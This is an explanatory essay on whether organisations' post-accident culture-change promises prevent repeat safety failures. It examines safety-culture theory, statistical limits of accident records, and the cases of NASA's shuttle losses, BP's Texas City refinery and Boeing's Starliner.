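# Do internal culture-change commitments prevent repeat safety failures?

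## What a culture-change commitment is, and how to tell whether it worked

After a serious accident or scandal, the leaders of the organisation responsible usually promise to change how its people think and act, as well as to repair what broke. They say that safety will come first, staff will speak up and managers will listen. This is a culture-change commitment. Oil companies, space agencies, nuclear operators, banks and, more recently, AI developers have made such commitments. The question is whether the promise, together with the campaigns, training and rules that tend to follow it, makes another failure less likely.

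It is hard to tell whether a culture-change commitment worked. "Culture" has no agreed meaning, so two people can disagree about whether the same company's culture changed. The most serious failures are rare, so a company may go a decade without one whether or not it reformed. Companies also make these commitments just after their worst failures, when their safety record would probably improve anyway.

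### Safety culture and safety climate

The term "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), an expert panel that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced it in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident and expanded on it in 1988, but did not explain how to check whether a plant had it. INSAG tried to do so in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), which defines the term as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which establishes that, "as an overriding priority", safety issues at a nuclear plant "receive the attention warranted by their significance". In any industry, safety culture is the shared beliefs and habits that determine how much weight safety gets in an organisation's decisions.

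INSAG admitted that the term had no consensus meaning, and its own definition is very wide. It covers attitudes, such as a readiness to question, and structural features, such as clear lines of authority, enough staff, and an independent unit that oversees safety and reports to senior managers. A company can therefore claim to be changing its culture whether it redraws its chain of command or runs a poster campaign. The definition also identifies a good culture by its result (safety gets the attention it deserves), which makes it easy to conclude after any accident that the culture must have been bad. INSAG expected every organisation that read the description to answer, "But this is what we do already", so it added a long list of questions about things that an inspector can observe.

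Safety climate is a narrower concept, covering what staff say, usually in a survey, about the priority that safety has at their workplace at a given time. The psychologist Dov Zohar introduced the idea in 1980. *Safety Culture Assessment and Continuous Improvement in Aviation* (Key, Hu and colleagues, 2023) recounts how he developed a 40-item questionnaire and used it in 20 industrial organisations. Employees largely agreed with one another, and their answers correlated with experienced safety inspectors' ratings.

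Climate and culture differ partly in depth. Griffin and Curcuruto (2016), in *Safety Climate in Organizations*, describe climate as perceptions that people can consciously report, and culture as the assumptions and values underneath. A climate survey records those perceptions at one point in time. Key and colleagues repeat a comparison of culture to personality and climate to mood. Researchers often ignore the distinction, and Griffin and Curcuruto note that numerous studies of "safety culture" actually use climate questionnaires. So when a company reports that its culture has improved, it may mean only that a survey score went up. That may still be worth something. Borys (2019), in *Organisational Culture*, judges the research linking climate to better occupational safety to be strong and the research linking culture to it to be weak.

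### Everyday injuries and large accidents

"Safety" also covers both personal safety and process safety. On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates industrial chemical accidents, urged BP to commission an independent review, and BP formed and paid for a panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker. The report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) focuses on the difference between these two kinds of safety.

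Personal safety concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which mostly hurt one worker at a time. Process safety is the prevention of rare, large accidents such as explosions. It requires different work, including inspecting equipment for corrosion and metal fatigue, maintaining alarms and shut-down devices, and analysing hazards before anyone changes the plant. A refinery operator can be good at personal safety and bad at process safety, as BP was. The panel found that BP had emphasised personal safety for years and had significantly improved it, but that its managers then misread the falling injury rate as a sign that process safety was acceptable.

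Readers of research can easily repeat BP's mistake. Managers and academics naturally track everyday injuries because these happen often enough to count, but a fall in such injuries isn't evidence that a programme has reduced the risk of explosions.

### Five kinds of commitment

Organisations promise very different things under the heading of culture. BP supplies examples of most of them.

| Kind | What the organisation undertakes to do | Example |
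|---|---|---|
| Declaration | State a value, a pledge or a target | BP's goal of "no accidents, no harm to people" |
| Campaign or training | Persuade or teach its staff | A course that teaches supervisors how to talk with their crews about safety |
| Compliance programme | Set rules for staff and check that they follow them | BP's internal standards on equipment inspections, critical alarms and near-miss investigations |
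| Structural change | Alter who decides, who can stop work, what it pays for and what it checks | The extra board member with process-safety expertise that the U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked BP to appoint |
| Outside oversight | Let outsiders examine it and report | BP's acceptance of the Baker panel |

A real reform usually combines several of these, and each can fail in its own way. BP had a "no accidents" goal, but the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel found that the company's leaders had not made sure that managers and workers understood what the goal required of them on process safety. Head office had also sent the refineries so many well-meant initiatives that the panel thought "initiative overload" might have made process safety worse. BP had internal standards too, but its management system did not ensure that the refineries met them on time. Organisational researchers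 use the term "decoupling" for such a gap between formal policy and what people do.

The first four kinds are internal, meaning that the organisation's own managers carry them out and can later let them lapse. Outside oversight is different, even when the organisation volunteers for it. BP could comment on the factual accuracy of the Baker panel's draft, but the panel alone decided what went into the final report. A more coercive form of outside oversight is a corporate monitor, an outside person or firm appointed under a legal settlement to check promised reforms.

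Only declarations and campaigns aim directly at attitudes, which is what most people mean by culture. Training may teach a skill or promote a value. A compliance programme works through rules and the chance of detection, and a structural change works through authority and money, though either may shift attitudes in time. INSAG's definition covers all of these, so any reform that works counts as a success for culture change, and nobody can ask whether the appeal to attitudes added anything. It is more useful to separate them and ask what declarations, campaigns and training achieve where nobody changes who decides or who checks.

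### What counts as a repeat

In an August 2005 press release, BP said it would "do everything possible to ensure nothing like it happens again". The scope of that promise depends on which accidents count as "like it".

On a narrow definition, a failure recurs when the same technical fault causes another one. On a broad definition, it recurs when a later failure in the same organisation shares an organisational cause with the earlier one, even if the technical cause differs. The two definitions can lead to very different verdicts, as NASA's two lost space shuttles show. Challenger was lost in 1986 after hot gas escaped past a rubber seal, called an O-ring, in a joint of one of its booster rockets. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in 2003 because a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and hit the wing. No O-ring destroyed another shuttle in the 17 years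 between the accidents, and Columbia's loss had an unrelated technical cause, so on the narrow definition the Challenger failure did not recur.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reaches the opposite conclusion, because it compares how NASA made decisions before the losses of Challenger and Columbia. The shuttle's design did not allow for eroded O-rings or serious foam strikes. When each first occurred, engineers concluded that the shuttle could tolerate the damage, and managers kept flying. After that, they treated new incidents as expected behaviour rather than as warnings, and each safe return seemed to justify accepting slightly worse damage on the next flight. This process is called the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept a repeated departure from a safety standard as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. The board found the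 same schedule pressure and the same weak internal safety system behind both losses. NASA had made many of the changes recommended after Challenger, but its managers undid them over time. The board said that it had "no confidence" in other corrective actions unless the organisation changed as well, and it expected people inside NASA to resist.

The broad definition must be the right one for judging a promise about culture, because replacing a faulty part such as a seal doesn't require a change of culture. But applying it takes judgement. Investigators look for organisational causes when they already know an accident happened, and schedule pressure and unheeded warnings probably exist in many large organisations that have had no accident. Diagnoses also change. INSAG first stressed the operators' actions at Chernobyl. By the time of the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1993), it had moved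 the emphasis to the faulty design of the reactor's control rods and safety systems. It kept the cultural explanation but widened it. A passage quoted in *Much ado about safety culture* (2006) attributes the accident to deficient safety culture throughout the Soviet bodies that designed, operated and regulated reactors. If an explanation can be widened this easily, almost any second accident could count as a repeat.

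One way to limit the stretching is to tie the test to the earlier remedy. A flowchart from EFCOG, a group of contractors to the US Department of Energy, has users check whether a new event indicates a failure of the corrective or preventive actions that followed previous ones. Besides showing that the events are similar, someone has to say what the organisation undertook to do and show that it either wasn't done or didn't help.

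### How little a clean record proves

Even if everyone agrees on what would count as a repeat, simple arithmetic shows that five years without one is weak evidence that the reform worked.

If an organisation has a major accident once every ten years on average, and accidents occur independently at a constant average rate, they form a Poisson process. At a rate of λ accidents a year, the probability of no accident in *t* years is e^(−λt). Without reform, λ is 0.1 and the chance of five years without an accident is e^(−0.5), or 0.61. If a reform halves the rate, the chance rises to e^(−0.25), or 0.78. Dividing the second probability by the first gives a likelihood ratio of 1.28, which measures how strongly five accident-free years favour "the reform halved the risk" over "the reform did nothing". An observer who began by thinking the two equally likely should now put the chance that the reform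 halved the risk at 56 per cent.

| Clean years | Probability with no reform | Probability if reform halved the rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 1.65 |
| 17 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 2.3 |
| 46 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 10 |

A ratio of 10, which is respectable evidence, takes about 46 clean years. As the bottom row shows, an organisation whose reform halved the risk has only a one in ten chance of such a long record, so most successful reforms of this size could never be confirmed this way. Even a reform that abolished accidents altogether would produce a ratio of only 1.65 after five years. The table includes a row for 17 years because NASA went that long between its two shuttle losses. The shuttle's true accident rate was surely not exactly one in ten years, but the row gives a rough idea of how little NASA's record should have reassured anyone in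 2002.

A single repeat accident is also weak evidence that a reform failed. By the same arithmetic, the chance of at least one accident within five years is 0.39 without reform and 0.22 with the rate halved, so a repeat is less than twice as likely if the reform had no effect as if it halved the rate. Most of what can be learned from a second accident comes from investigating why it happened.

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel warned that time without a process accident does not necessarily show that all is well and may breed complacency. The usual remedy is to count more frequent events. The IAEA notes in its guidance that as incidents become fewer, the data no longer support meaningful statistical conclusions, and it recommends following trends in minor events and near misses instead. This helps if the minor events share causes with major accidents, but the injuries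 BP counted did not. Near-miss counts also depend on people's willingness to report. A good campaign may make people more willing, so the count can rise even as the plant gets safer.

### Why bad years improve on their own

Frequent events can mislead in a different way, because sites chosen after an unusually bad year will probably improve without any help. Suppose a company has 1,000 sites, each averaging 4 injuries a year, again as a Poisson process. In a given year, about 51 sites will record 8 or more injuries by chance alone, averaging about 8.7. Head office sends those sites a safety campaign that has no effect. The next year they average 4 injuries, a drop of more than half, and about 96% of them record fewer injuries than the year before.

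This is regression to the mean: an unusually bad period tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, whether or not anyone reformed anything. In real companies, some sites are more dangerous than others, so a group picked for its bad year will include some with lasting problems, and its numbers will fall less than if the bad year had been chance alone. Some of the fall will still be due to chance, and a before-and-after comparison cannot show how much. The problem is especially serious for culture-change commitments because companies make them in response to a bad year.

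A comparison group solves the problem. Head office could run the campaign at half of the 51 sites, chosen at random. If the campaign does nothing, injuries fall from 8.7 a year to 4 in both halves. If it prevents a quarter of injuries, they fall to 3 in the chosen half and 4 in the other, so the campaign's effect is one injury a year. A manager who looked only at the chosen sites would see a fall of 65 per cent and credit the campaign with all of it.

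Researchers cannot randomly assign a company to make or not make a commitment after a catastrophe. The nearest substitute is to compare it with similar companies that had no accident and made no commitment, or to compare a whole industry before and after it changed its rules. Pooling companies also provides more data, since ten companies observed for five years supply 50 company-years. These comparisons are rarely clean, because a large accident also frightens similar companies. The Baker panel addressed its advice to other refining and chemical companies as well as to BP, and any that followed it would have made BP's reform look less effective than it was.

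## Why a commitment might change conduct, and why it might not

Accident counts rarely show whether a promise worked, so it helps to know how one could work. A chief executive who promises to put safety first won't be in the control room when an operator has to decide whether to shut down a unit that is running abnormally. For the promise to matter, something has to change the decisions of that operator or of the managers who set the operator's schedule and budget. Researchers disagree about what changes those decisions, and some doubt that a promise can.

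### What supervisors do when the job is late

Zohar, the psychologist who introduced the concept of safety climate, also explained how it forms. Most workers rarely meet the executives who write safety policies, but they see their supervisor every day. They learn most from her when safety and output conflict, for example when a job is late and a machine guard is broken. If she tells them to carry on, they conclude that output comes first, whatever the official policy. After enough of these decisions, the crew comes to share a view of how much safety really counts. They act on it because they expect her to praise or blame them accordingly.

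If Zohar is right, a culture-change commitment works when it changes what supervisors do at those moments. A speech that doesn't change their behavior should achieve nothing, and a company could get results by changing it without a speech. Zohar's explanation is unusually specific. In *Taming Prometheus* (2009), the sociologist Susan Silbey complains that people who treat culture as a cause of safety often don't explain how it works, and she cites Zohar as an exception.

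Supervisors may have little reason to change, because their own managers usually judge them on output. Giving them a reason takes much more than a training course. *Safety Policy and Leadership*, in the International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia, states that a policy making supervisors responsible for safety means nothing unless someone defines their tasks, measures whether they do them and rewards them for it.

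Zohar's account also fits some hazards better than others. When a guard is broken, the supervisor has to choose what to do while the crew watches. Corrosion inside a pipe or a head-office decision to postpone an inspection doesn't give the supervisor that choice. Better supervision could therefore reduce everyday injuries but leave the risk of an explosion roughly unchanged.

### Habits of organisations that rarely fail

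Aircraft carriers, nuclear plants and air traffic control do dangerous work with few disasters. Karl Weick, Karlene Roberts, Kathleen Sutcliffe and others called them "high-reliability organisations" and looked for what they had in common. Silbey lists five habits from this research. Staff are preoccupied with failure, resist simple explanations, pay close attention to front-line operations, and build the capacity to recover from surprises. They also keep the structure loose enough for decisions to move to whoever knows most about the problem, a habit later writers call deference to expertise.

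These habits are supposed to prevent accidents by catching trouble early. Someone notices a small anomaly and reports it because colleagues treat such reports as useful. A person who understands the anomaly and has the authority to act then fixes the fault before it combines with others. A commitment could reduce repeat failures by making such reports routine and by letting a junior expert overrule a senior manager. Asking people to speak up would do little if the expert still couldn't stop the job.

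The evidence for the idea is weaker than its popularity suggests. Listing the features that organisations with good records share doesn't show that those features produced the records, and Silbey notes that some organisations with the same features are not reliably safe. When one of them fails, she writes, advocates have either blamed poor management or changed the definition of reliability. They at first excluded learning by trial and error from the theory, but later came to value it. She also cites a comparison of two American nuclear plants that pursued reliability in quite different ways, so there may be no single set of habits for a company to copy after a disaster.

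The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the theory on American nuclear weapons, which seemed a model of reliability because there had never been an accidental nuclear explosion. Silbey recounts that Sagan went through declassified records and found repeated near misses, violated protocols and no sign that senior officers had learned from one incident to the next. Rival groups inside the military hid information from one another. In 1968 a bomber carrying four thermonuclear weapons crashed in Greenland, and the conventional explosives in all four went off. There was no nuclear explosion, partly because engineers had designed the bombs to survive a crash. Part of the good record was therefore due to engineering, and Sagan attributed much of the rest to luck.

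### Changing the structure first

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argues in *Why 'safety cultures' don't work* (2014) that oil and gas companies will never become high-reliability organisations through campaigns for the "hearts and minds" of front-line staff. He has written books on the Texas City explosion and the 2010 blowout at BP's Macondo well, which destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig.

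Hopkins argues that people learn most from experience, and almost nobody has experienced a major accident. Bonuses and quarterly results also reward speed. A drilling crew that relies on one barrier in a well where theory requires two or three will usually get away with it, and will learn that one is enough, a lesson no campaign can overcome. He argues that leaders can control what people do but not what they think, and that attitudes follow behavior. His example is seat belts. Drivers once mocked people who wore them, then many countries made them compulsory, and most drivers now think wearing one is sensible.

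For a company that has just promised to change, this means altering reporting lines, measurement and pay before addressing attitudes. In the design described in an article from IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, process-safety specialists answer to a chief engineer or chief risk officer, who answers directly to the chief executive. Senior people in the same reporting line judge the specialists' performance, and the specialists get no bonuses for production, profit or cost reduction. BP had the reverse arrangement at Texas City. According to Engineers Ireland's *Texas City refinery explosion*, head office tracked whether each site met its cost-cutting targets but left process safety to the site.

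Hopkins also wants companies to count the events that precede disasters. Air traffic controllers record and study every case in which two aircraft come closer than the required distance, even if they are more than a mile apart. Drillers could do the same with "kicks", in which they briefly lose control of a well. A month before the Macondo blowout, the crew had a kick and took about 30 minutes to recognise it, which Hopkins considers far too long.

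Hopkins's seat-belt comparison makes his case look a little stronger than it is, because it is easier for a police officer to see whether a driver is wearing a belt than for anyone to see whether a crew has cut corners on a cement job. He concedes that the further a warning sign is from the disaster, the harder it is to make people take it seriously.

People can also work around a structure. A manager who can't overrule the safety officer can still cut her budget or leave her out of meetings. If pay depends on having few kicks (unplanned flows of fluid into a well), crews have a reason to stop reporting them. Managers can also dismantle a structure, as NASA's did after Challenger.

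There is little evidence of how well the design works. Hopkins reports that BP gave its safety specialists power and a voice in the boardroom after Macondo, and the IChemE article credits this with a significant improvement in process safety. That assessment comes from an author who recommends the design. Hopkins himself observes that companies are often very good in the years after an accident, so BP might have improved for a while even if it had kept its old reporting lines.

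He doesn't ignore attitudes either. He praises air traffic controllers for constantly retelling the story of a 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen in Germany, which killed 71 people. The Baker panel gave culture more weight than he does, arguing that even the best safety management systems would be largely ineffective without a healthy safety culture. Both could be right about what a safe company ends up looking like, but they differ over what a company should change first. That difference matters a good deal to a company that has just had an accident and has limited time and money.

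### Promises that stay on paper

In all these accounts, a commitment can work if it reaches the right people or changes the right rules. Research on decoupling, the gap between formal policies and what people do, gives reasons to expect that commitments often won't work. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) traces the idea of decoupling to a 1977 theory by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan.

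Meyer and Rowan argued that when outsiders can't easily measure an organisation's results, they look for recognised signs of good management, such as a safety department, written rules and a training programme. An organisation without them looks negligent. But rules adopted to satisfy outsiders often get in the way of the work, so the organisation keeps the rules, lets staff carry on much as before, and avoids inspections that would expose the difference between the rules and the work. Boards and regulators may go along with this, because an inspection implies distrust.

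This can happen without anyone lying, because staff may sincerely believe in the programme and assume that their colleagues are following it. Meyer and Rowan included promises of reform among the ways of coping with the conflict. Leaders describe the present as unworkable and promise improvements, which keeps outside support but concedes that current arrangements are defective. Many statements made after an accident fit this description.

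The theory implies that a company under pressure will quickly adopt measures that outsiders can see, but will be slow to check whether those measures changed anything. The gap between adopting and checking should be widest where results are hardest to judge. Preventing rare accidents is an extreme case, since even a company that does nothing will probably go several years without one.

Decoupling isn't always deliberate. Crilly and colleagues studied 17 multinationals through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them, and found that firms under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. When local managers responded without coordinating across the firm, some gaps were intentional and others arose unplanned. Better coordination might close an unplanned gap, but a deliberate one probably needs an outside inspector.

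Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, describe a different failure, which they consider more common and more consequential. An organisation follows its policy, but the policy doesn't achieve its purpose. Suppose every supervisor at a refinery completes a safety course and applies it, but the risk of an explosion stays the same because the course didn't cover corroded pipes. An auditor who compared policy with practice would find nothing wrong. Bromley and Powell expect this failure where the link between means and ends is hard to see, and they expect such organisations to grow more complicated, divert resources from their main goals and keep reforming themselves. The "initiative overload" at BP's refineries looks a lot like that pattern.

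### How standards slip after a sincere start

A commitment may also change conduct for a while and then lose its effect. The sociologist Diane Vaughan's account of the normalisation of deviance explains how this can happen without anyone deciding to lower a standard. As Silbey summarises it, people fit surprises into familiar categories because work would otherwise stop every time something unexpected happened. Once an anomaly has a label and a standard response, people see the next one as more of the same, which hides the early stages of a disaster.

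An extreme example is an oil leak in California that ran continuously for 38 years into the Guadalupe Dunes, between Los Angeles and San Francisco. The agencies responsible were set up to deal with sudden, dramatic spills. Silbey writes that because this one never stopped, people treated it as routine until oil appeared in the ocean nearby.

A promise to be more vigilant does little against this process, because the people involved already think they are vigilant. Vaughan compared NASA with American air traffic control, where staff openly discuss even the most minor deviations, and found that this routine made them quicker to notice trouble. A commitment that created such a routine might work, if the routine continued through the years when nothing went wrong.

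Cost and workload make that survival difficult. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictures people in an organisation as moving within a space that has three limits. The company fails if their way of working costs too much, they can't keep up if it takes too much effort, and an accident happens if it becomes too unsafe. Managers push everyone away from the first limit, and people's preference for less effort pushes them away from the second. People constantly make small adjustments to how they work, in no particular direction, and these two pressures turn the adjustments into a steady drift towards an accident.

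People who are drifting toward an accident can't easily see it. A hazardous plant has several layers of protection, so when one fails nothing visible happens. Before a ferry capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987, people making separate decisions had added equipment, allowed too many passengers, increased time pressure and changed how the ship docked. Each decision made sense to the person who made it, but none of them could see how the decisions combined. Rasmussen argues that if the final error in such an accident had been avoided, another would probably have caused an accident later.

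He describes safety-culture campaigns as a "counter gradient", a push against the pressure to reduce cost and effort, which works only while someone keeps pushing. Suppose, for example, that an organisation's practices are 10 units from the safety limit and drift 1 unit closer each year.

| What the organisation does | Years until it crosses the limit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 |
| Runs a campaign that stops the drift for two years, then lapses | 12 |
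| Permanently halves the pressure, for instance by changing bonuses | 20 |

Real drift would be irregular and nobody knows the distances, but the example shows how a company can still have a second accident after a successful campaign and several good years. Rasmussen doubted that wider safety margins would last, because people tend to use them up. He preferred to make the limits visible and let people practise working near them.

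He drew his evidence from court reports on disasters such as Bhopal, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl, so it has the same hindsight problem as any accident investigation. To show that drift causes accidents rather than just precedes them, someone would have to measure it in companies that stayed safe.

### Accidents that no culture prevents

The sociologist Charles Perrow went further, arguing in a book first published in 1984 that some technologies will have serious accidents whoever runs them. Silbey sets out the two properties he had in mind. The first is complexity, which means that many parts interact and operators have to infer what is happening from indirect information. The second is tight coupling, which means that one step follows another quickly, with little slack and few alternatives. Parts always fail eventually. In a complex system the failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw, and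 in a tightly coupled one they spread before anyone works out what is happening.

A culture-change commitment could still prevent ordinary accidents in such a system, but some risk would remain until someone simplified the technology, loosened the links between its parts or gave it up. Extra safeguards can add to the risk by giving the system more parts. The bomber that crashed in Greenland was flying as a safeguard, because the United States kept armed aircraft in the air so that it could still retaliate after an attack.

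The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel wrote at the start of its report, "Process safety accidents can be prevented". It found underfunded management and under-resourced safety programmes at BP's American refineries, problems a company can fix without abandoning refineries. Texas City therefore shows that Perrow's theory is too easy an excuse, though it doesn't refute the theory, which is about what happens to certain systems in the long run.

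### Who has the power to stop work

Silbey objects when executives blame an accident on culture, because this suggests that everyone in the company shares responsibility and wants the same thing. But managers gain more from output than workers do, and they have more say over how much risk to run. Workers often know about a danger but can't get anyone senior to believe them. She notes that advocates of safety culture recommend clear lines of command without asking whether the hierarchy silences people. Stian Antonsen, a Norwegian safety researcher, has also criticised the field for neglecting power.

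Silbey recounts that after the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, a spokesman for the American chemical industry pointed to differences in "safety culture" between the United States and other countries. Eight months later, Union Carbide had a similar accident at a sister plant in West Virginia. Inspectors who had earlier declared that plant in good order now cited hundreds of long-standing violations. After Texas City, BP named worker fatigue as a root cause, although workers were also tired at sites with no major accident. Silbey reports that the panel traced the fatigue to managers, who had relied on routine overtime instead of hiring more workers.

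Silbey thinks a promise is unlikely to last unless someone with different interests can enforce it, such as a regulator, a union, an insurer or a court. She counted more than 2,250 articles that mentioned safety culture between 2000 and 2007, up from 570 in the previous decade, and links the growth to the weakening of those outside forces. That link is speculative, because the two trends may only coincide, and Silbey claims only an affinity between them.

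Defenders of the concept accept much of this. Myers, Nyce and Dekker (2014) agree that "safety culture" can lose analytical rigour when researchers narrow culture to safety alone. They propose borrowing a more precise idea of culture from sociology and anthropology, because they think it can still help explain injuries. Silbey accepts that talking about culture need not mean blaming workers. The panel's report on BP mentions safety culture more than 390 times and places responsibility on the board. Her critique therefore applies mainly to commitments under which staff are asked to change but the people who set budgets, staffing and production targets are not.

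### Where the theories can be tested

Many of these theories can explain almost any accident afterwards. They are more useful where they lead to different expectations beforehand.

| What researchers could do | One expectation | A rival expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Change how supervisors behave, leaving pay and reporting lines alone | Safety improves, because staff take their cue from supervisors | It barely improves, because pay and authority still favour output |
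| Keep measuring after a campaign ends | New habits sustain themselves | The gains fade as cost and workload reassert themselves |
| Compare written policy with daily practice | Staff don't follow the policy | Staff follow it, and accidents are as common as before |
| Compare organisations that run the same technology | Some are much safer than others for decades | Accident rates depend mostly on complexity and coupling |
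| Compare similar promises with and without outside enforcement | Committed leaders get results in both cases | Only the enforced promises last |

If the gains from supervisor training faded after two years, the result would fit both Hopkins's theory and Rasmussen's. To tell the theories apart, researchers would need to study a company that had also changed its reporting lines and bonuses. Hopkins would expect that company's gains to last, while Rasmussen would expect them to shrink as people gradually found ways around the new arrangements, unless the changes had reduced the pressure itself.

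The kind of evidence available also depends on the outcome being studied. Researchers can run trials on supervisors' behaviour or everyday injuries, where Zohar's theory is strongest. Perrow and Rasmussen mainly tried to explain disasters, which researchers have to study through case histories and comparisons across many companies and years.

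## Organisations that promised to change and failed again

NASA, BP, Boeing and the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) each had a serious failure, promised to reform how their people worked, and later failed again. Investigators examined all four more than once, so their promises can be compared with what their staff did afterwards.

Each organisation left some promises unfulfilled, where better enforcement might have helped, and kept others that did not prevent the next failure.

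### NASA: from Challenger to Columbia

On the evening before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the booster rockets, advised NASA to wait for warmer weather. NASA's booster manager replied, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Thiokol's managers then voted without the engineers and withdrew the advice. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died.

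The presidential commission on the Challenger disaster, led by former Secretary of State William Rogers, found that NASA had made its contractor prove that launching was unsafe instead of requiring proof that it was safe. It called NASA's safety system "silent". Nobody had thought to invite a safety officer to the conference call the evening before the launch. The commission also blamed the pressure to fly more often.

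The commission mostly asked for structural changes. It wanted a flight rate that NASA's resources could support. It also wanted a new headquarters safety office with enough staff, direct authority over safety throughout the agency, and independence from the programmes it checked.

NASA made many of these changes. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA took 32 months to redesign the boosters and return to flight. It moved management of the shuttle to headquarters, appointed new directors at three of its centres and created the safety office. But the office, which was meant to be independent, never got direct authority, and each space flight centre kept its own safety staff, who answered to the centre's director. In 1990 Congress's auditors found that those staff got most of their funding from the activities they were checking. The auditors raised the idea of funding safety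 centrally, but the Board found that NASA had still not done so 13 years later.

Other safeguards weakened over time. The shuttle programme lost 40 per cent of its purchasing power in a decade. In 1996 NASA handed much of the shuttle's operation to a single contractor, gave up tens of thousands of mandatory government inspections and lost much of its own safety expertise. Investigators found that by the time of the Columbia accident, one person held at least three safety posts.

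NASA also made some changes that lasted but didn't help. After Challenger, it began to label anomalies "in-family" if they fell within past experience, so that staff could concentrate on unfamiliar ones. Foam strikes had happened before, so they were labelled in-family and got less attention. NASA changed its pre-launch reviews too, but senior managers still relied on risk assessments that lost detail at every level of management they passed through.

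The clearest example is what the safety officers did during Columbia's last flight in 2003. Engineers who had seen the foam hit the wing wanted the military to photograph the damage. Managers cancelled one request and told the engineers to show a "mandatory need" for the pictures, without explaining how. As in 1986, the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. Safety officers, absent in 1986, attended the meetings this time, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that they "simply listened and concurred". They still depended on the programme they were supposed to question.

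The reforms may even have done some harm. The board thought they encouraged NASA's managers to believe that the shuttle was safe. In briefings after the accident, the managers said that any employee could stop work at the first hint of a problem, but the board found that this was untrue. Steven Wallace, a board member, said "It didn't get fixed last time", as quoted in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Investigators find 'echoes' of previous shuttle disaster*.

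The Columbia Accident Investigation Board held the White House and Congress, which set NASA's budget, partly responsible for the accident, along with NASA's managers. A stronger promise from NASA's leaders in 1986 could not have paid for the inspectors the agency later lost.

### NASA hires a culture-change firm

The board wrote that NASA's renewed vigilance after Columbia "will inevitably dissipate over time". NASA's response included an unusually explicit attempt to change attitudes. Government Executive's *Culture crash* (2004) reported that in February 2004 NASA hired Behavioral Science Technology (BST), a Californian consulting firm, on a five-year contract worth up to $10 million. The contract called for measurable improvement within six months and broad change by 2007.

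BST began with a survey, which found good teamwork within groups but weaker communication about safety from staff to their superiors, according to NASA (2004). Some workers waited until the end of a group interview to describe in private the barriers to this communication. The reporter Marcia Dunn noted that the survey covered only NASA's own employees, although contractors by then did much of the work on the shuttle.

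BST's consultants started with the 10 to 15 most senior executives at NASA headquarters, then trained and observed staff at field sites. About six months into the work, they repeated the survey in the groups they had worked with. BST's president called the progress "real" and unusually fast in SpaceNews' *BST project leaders discuss their new NASA report/survey*. But in February 2005 BST reported that a significant share of staff at the targeted sites had noticed no change.

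NASA ended the contract that June, after 16 months and about $4.5 million, according to Government Executive's *NASA cancels $10 million culture change contract* (2005). The agency gave no specific reason. Sean O'Keefe, the administrator who had started the programme, had left in February, and his successor approved the cancellation.

None of this shows whether the programme worked. BST measured its own success with its own questionnaire, over a short period and apparently without a comparison group, and the cancellation isn't evidence of failure. The episode does show how easily a five-year commitment can end when the leader who made it leaves. NASA later developed its own anonymous safety-culture survey, which includes contractors. In NASA (2019), the staff who run the survey credit it with improvements across the agency, but they are not neutral judges.

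After the Columbia accident, the shuttle flew 22 more missions without losing a crew before it retired in 2011. NASA had lost two shuttles in the programme's first 113 flights. At that rate, the chance of 22 flights without a loss is about 68 per cent, so this record would have been likely even if NASA had improved nothing.

### Starliner

In June 2024 two astronauts flew to the International Space Station in Starliner, a capsule that Boeing built and operated for NASA. Five thrusters failed on the approach, and the capsule temporarily couldn't move forward to dock. The crew recovered four of the thrusters and docked. NASA later sent Starliner home without a crew and brought the astronauts back on a SpaceX capsule, so a planned stay of about eight days lasted more than eight months.

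After Starliner's first uncrewed test went wrong in 2019, NASA said it would assess Boeing's workplace culture before any crewed flight. Thrusters failed on both uncrewed tests. When NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, released an independent team's report on the crewed flight in February 2026, he said the investigations that followed those tests had often stopped before they reached the cause. NASA had accepted the risk of further thruster trouble without determining whether the thrusters could withstand the heat.

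The team interviewed 66 people about the organisation. Some felt they had to show that the capsule was unsafe, rather than Boeing having to show that it was safe, according to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026). Investigators had criticised the same reversal after Challenger and Columbia. One person compared arguing the opposing side to "pushing a rock uphill", and others remembered shouting in meetings. In 41 of the 60 months before the flight, the official launch date was less than six months away. Isaacman also blamed "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue", according to Central Florida Public Media's *NASA chief blames Boeing, agency for failed Starliner astronaut mission* (2026).

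The team named three root causes. NASA had taken a hands-off approach early in the programme and so knew too little about the capsule. Boeing's systems engineering was inadequate. NASA also wanted two companies able to carry astronauts, so it accepted more risk. Assessing Boeing's workplace culture could have helped with the systems engineering at most, because the other two causes came from NASA's own policy.

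On the broad definition, Starliner looks like a partial repeat. Once again, NASA's managers worked under schedule pressure and some staff found it hard to dissent. But this time nobody died, and those who wanted to bring the astronauts home another way prevailed. Crew safety remained the main subject of the discussions. Tribou reported in *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue* that the agency's standing safety panel had even praised NASA's handling of the mission a year earlier. Some of NASA's reforms may therefore have helped, even though the process was ugly.

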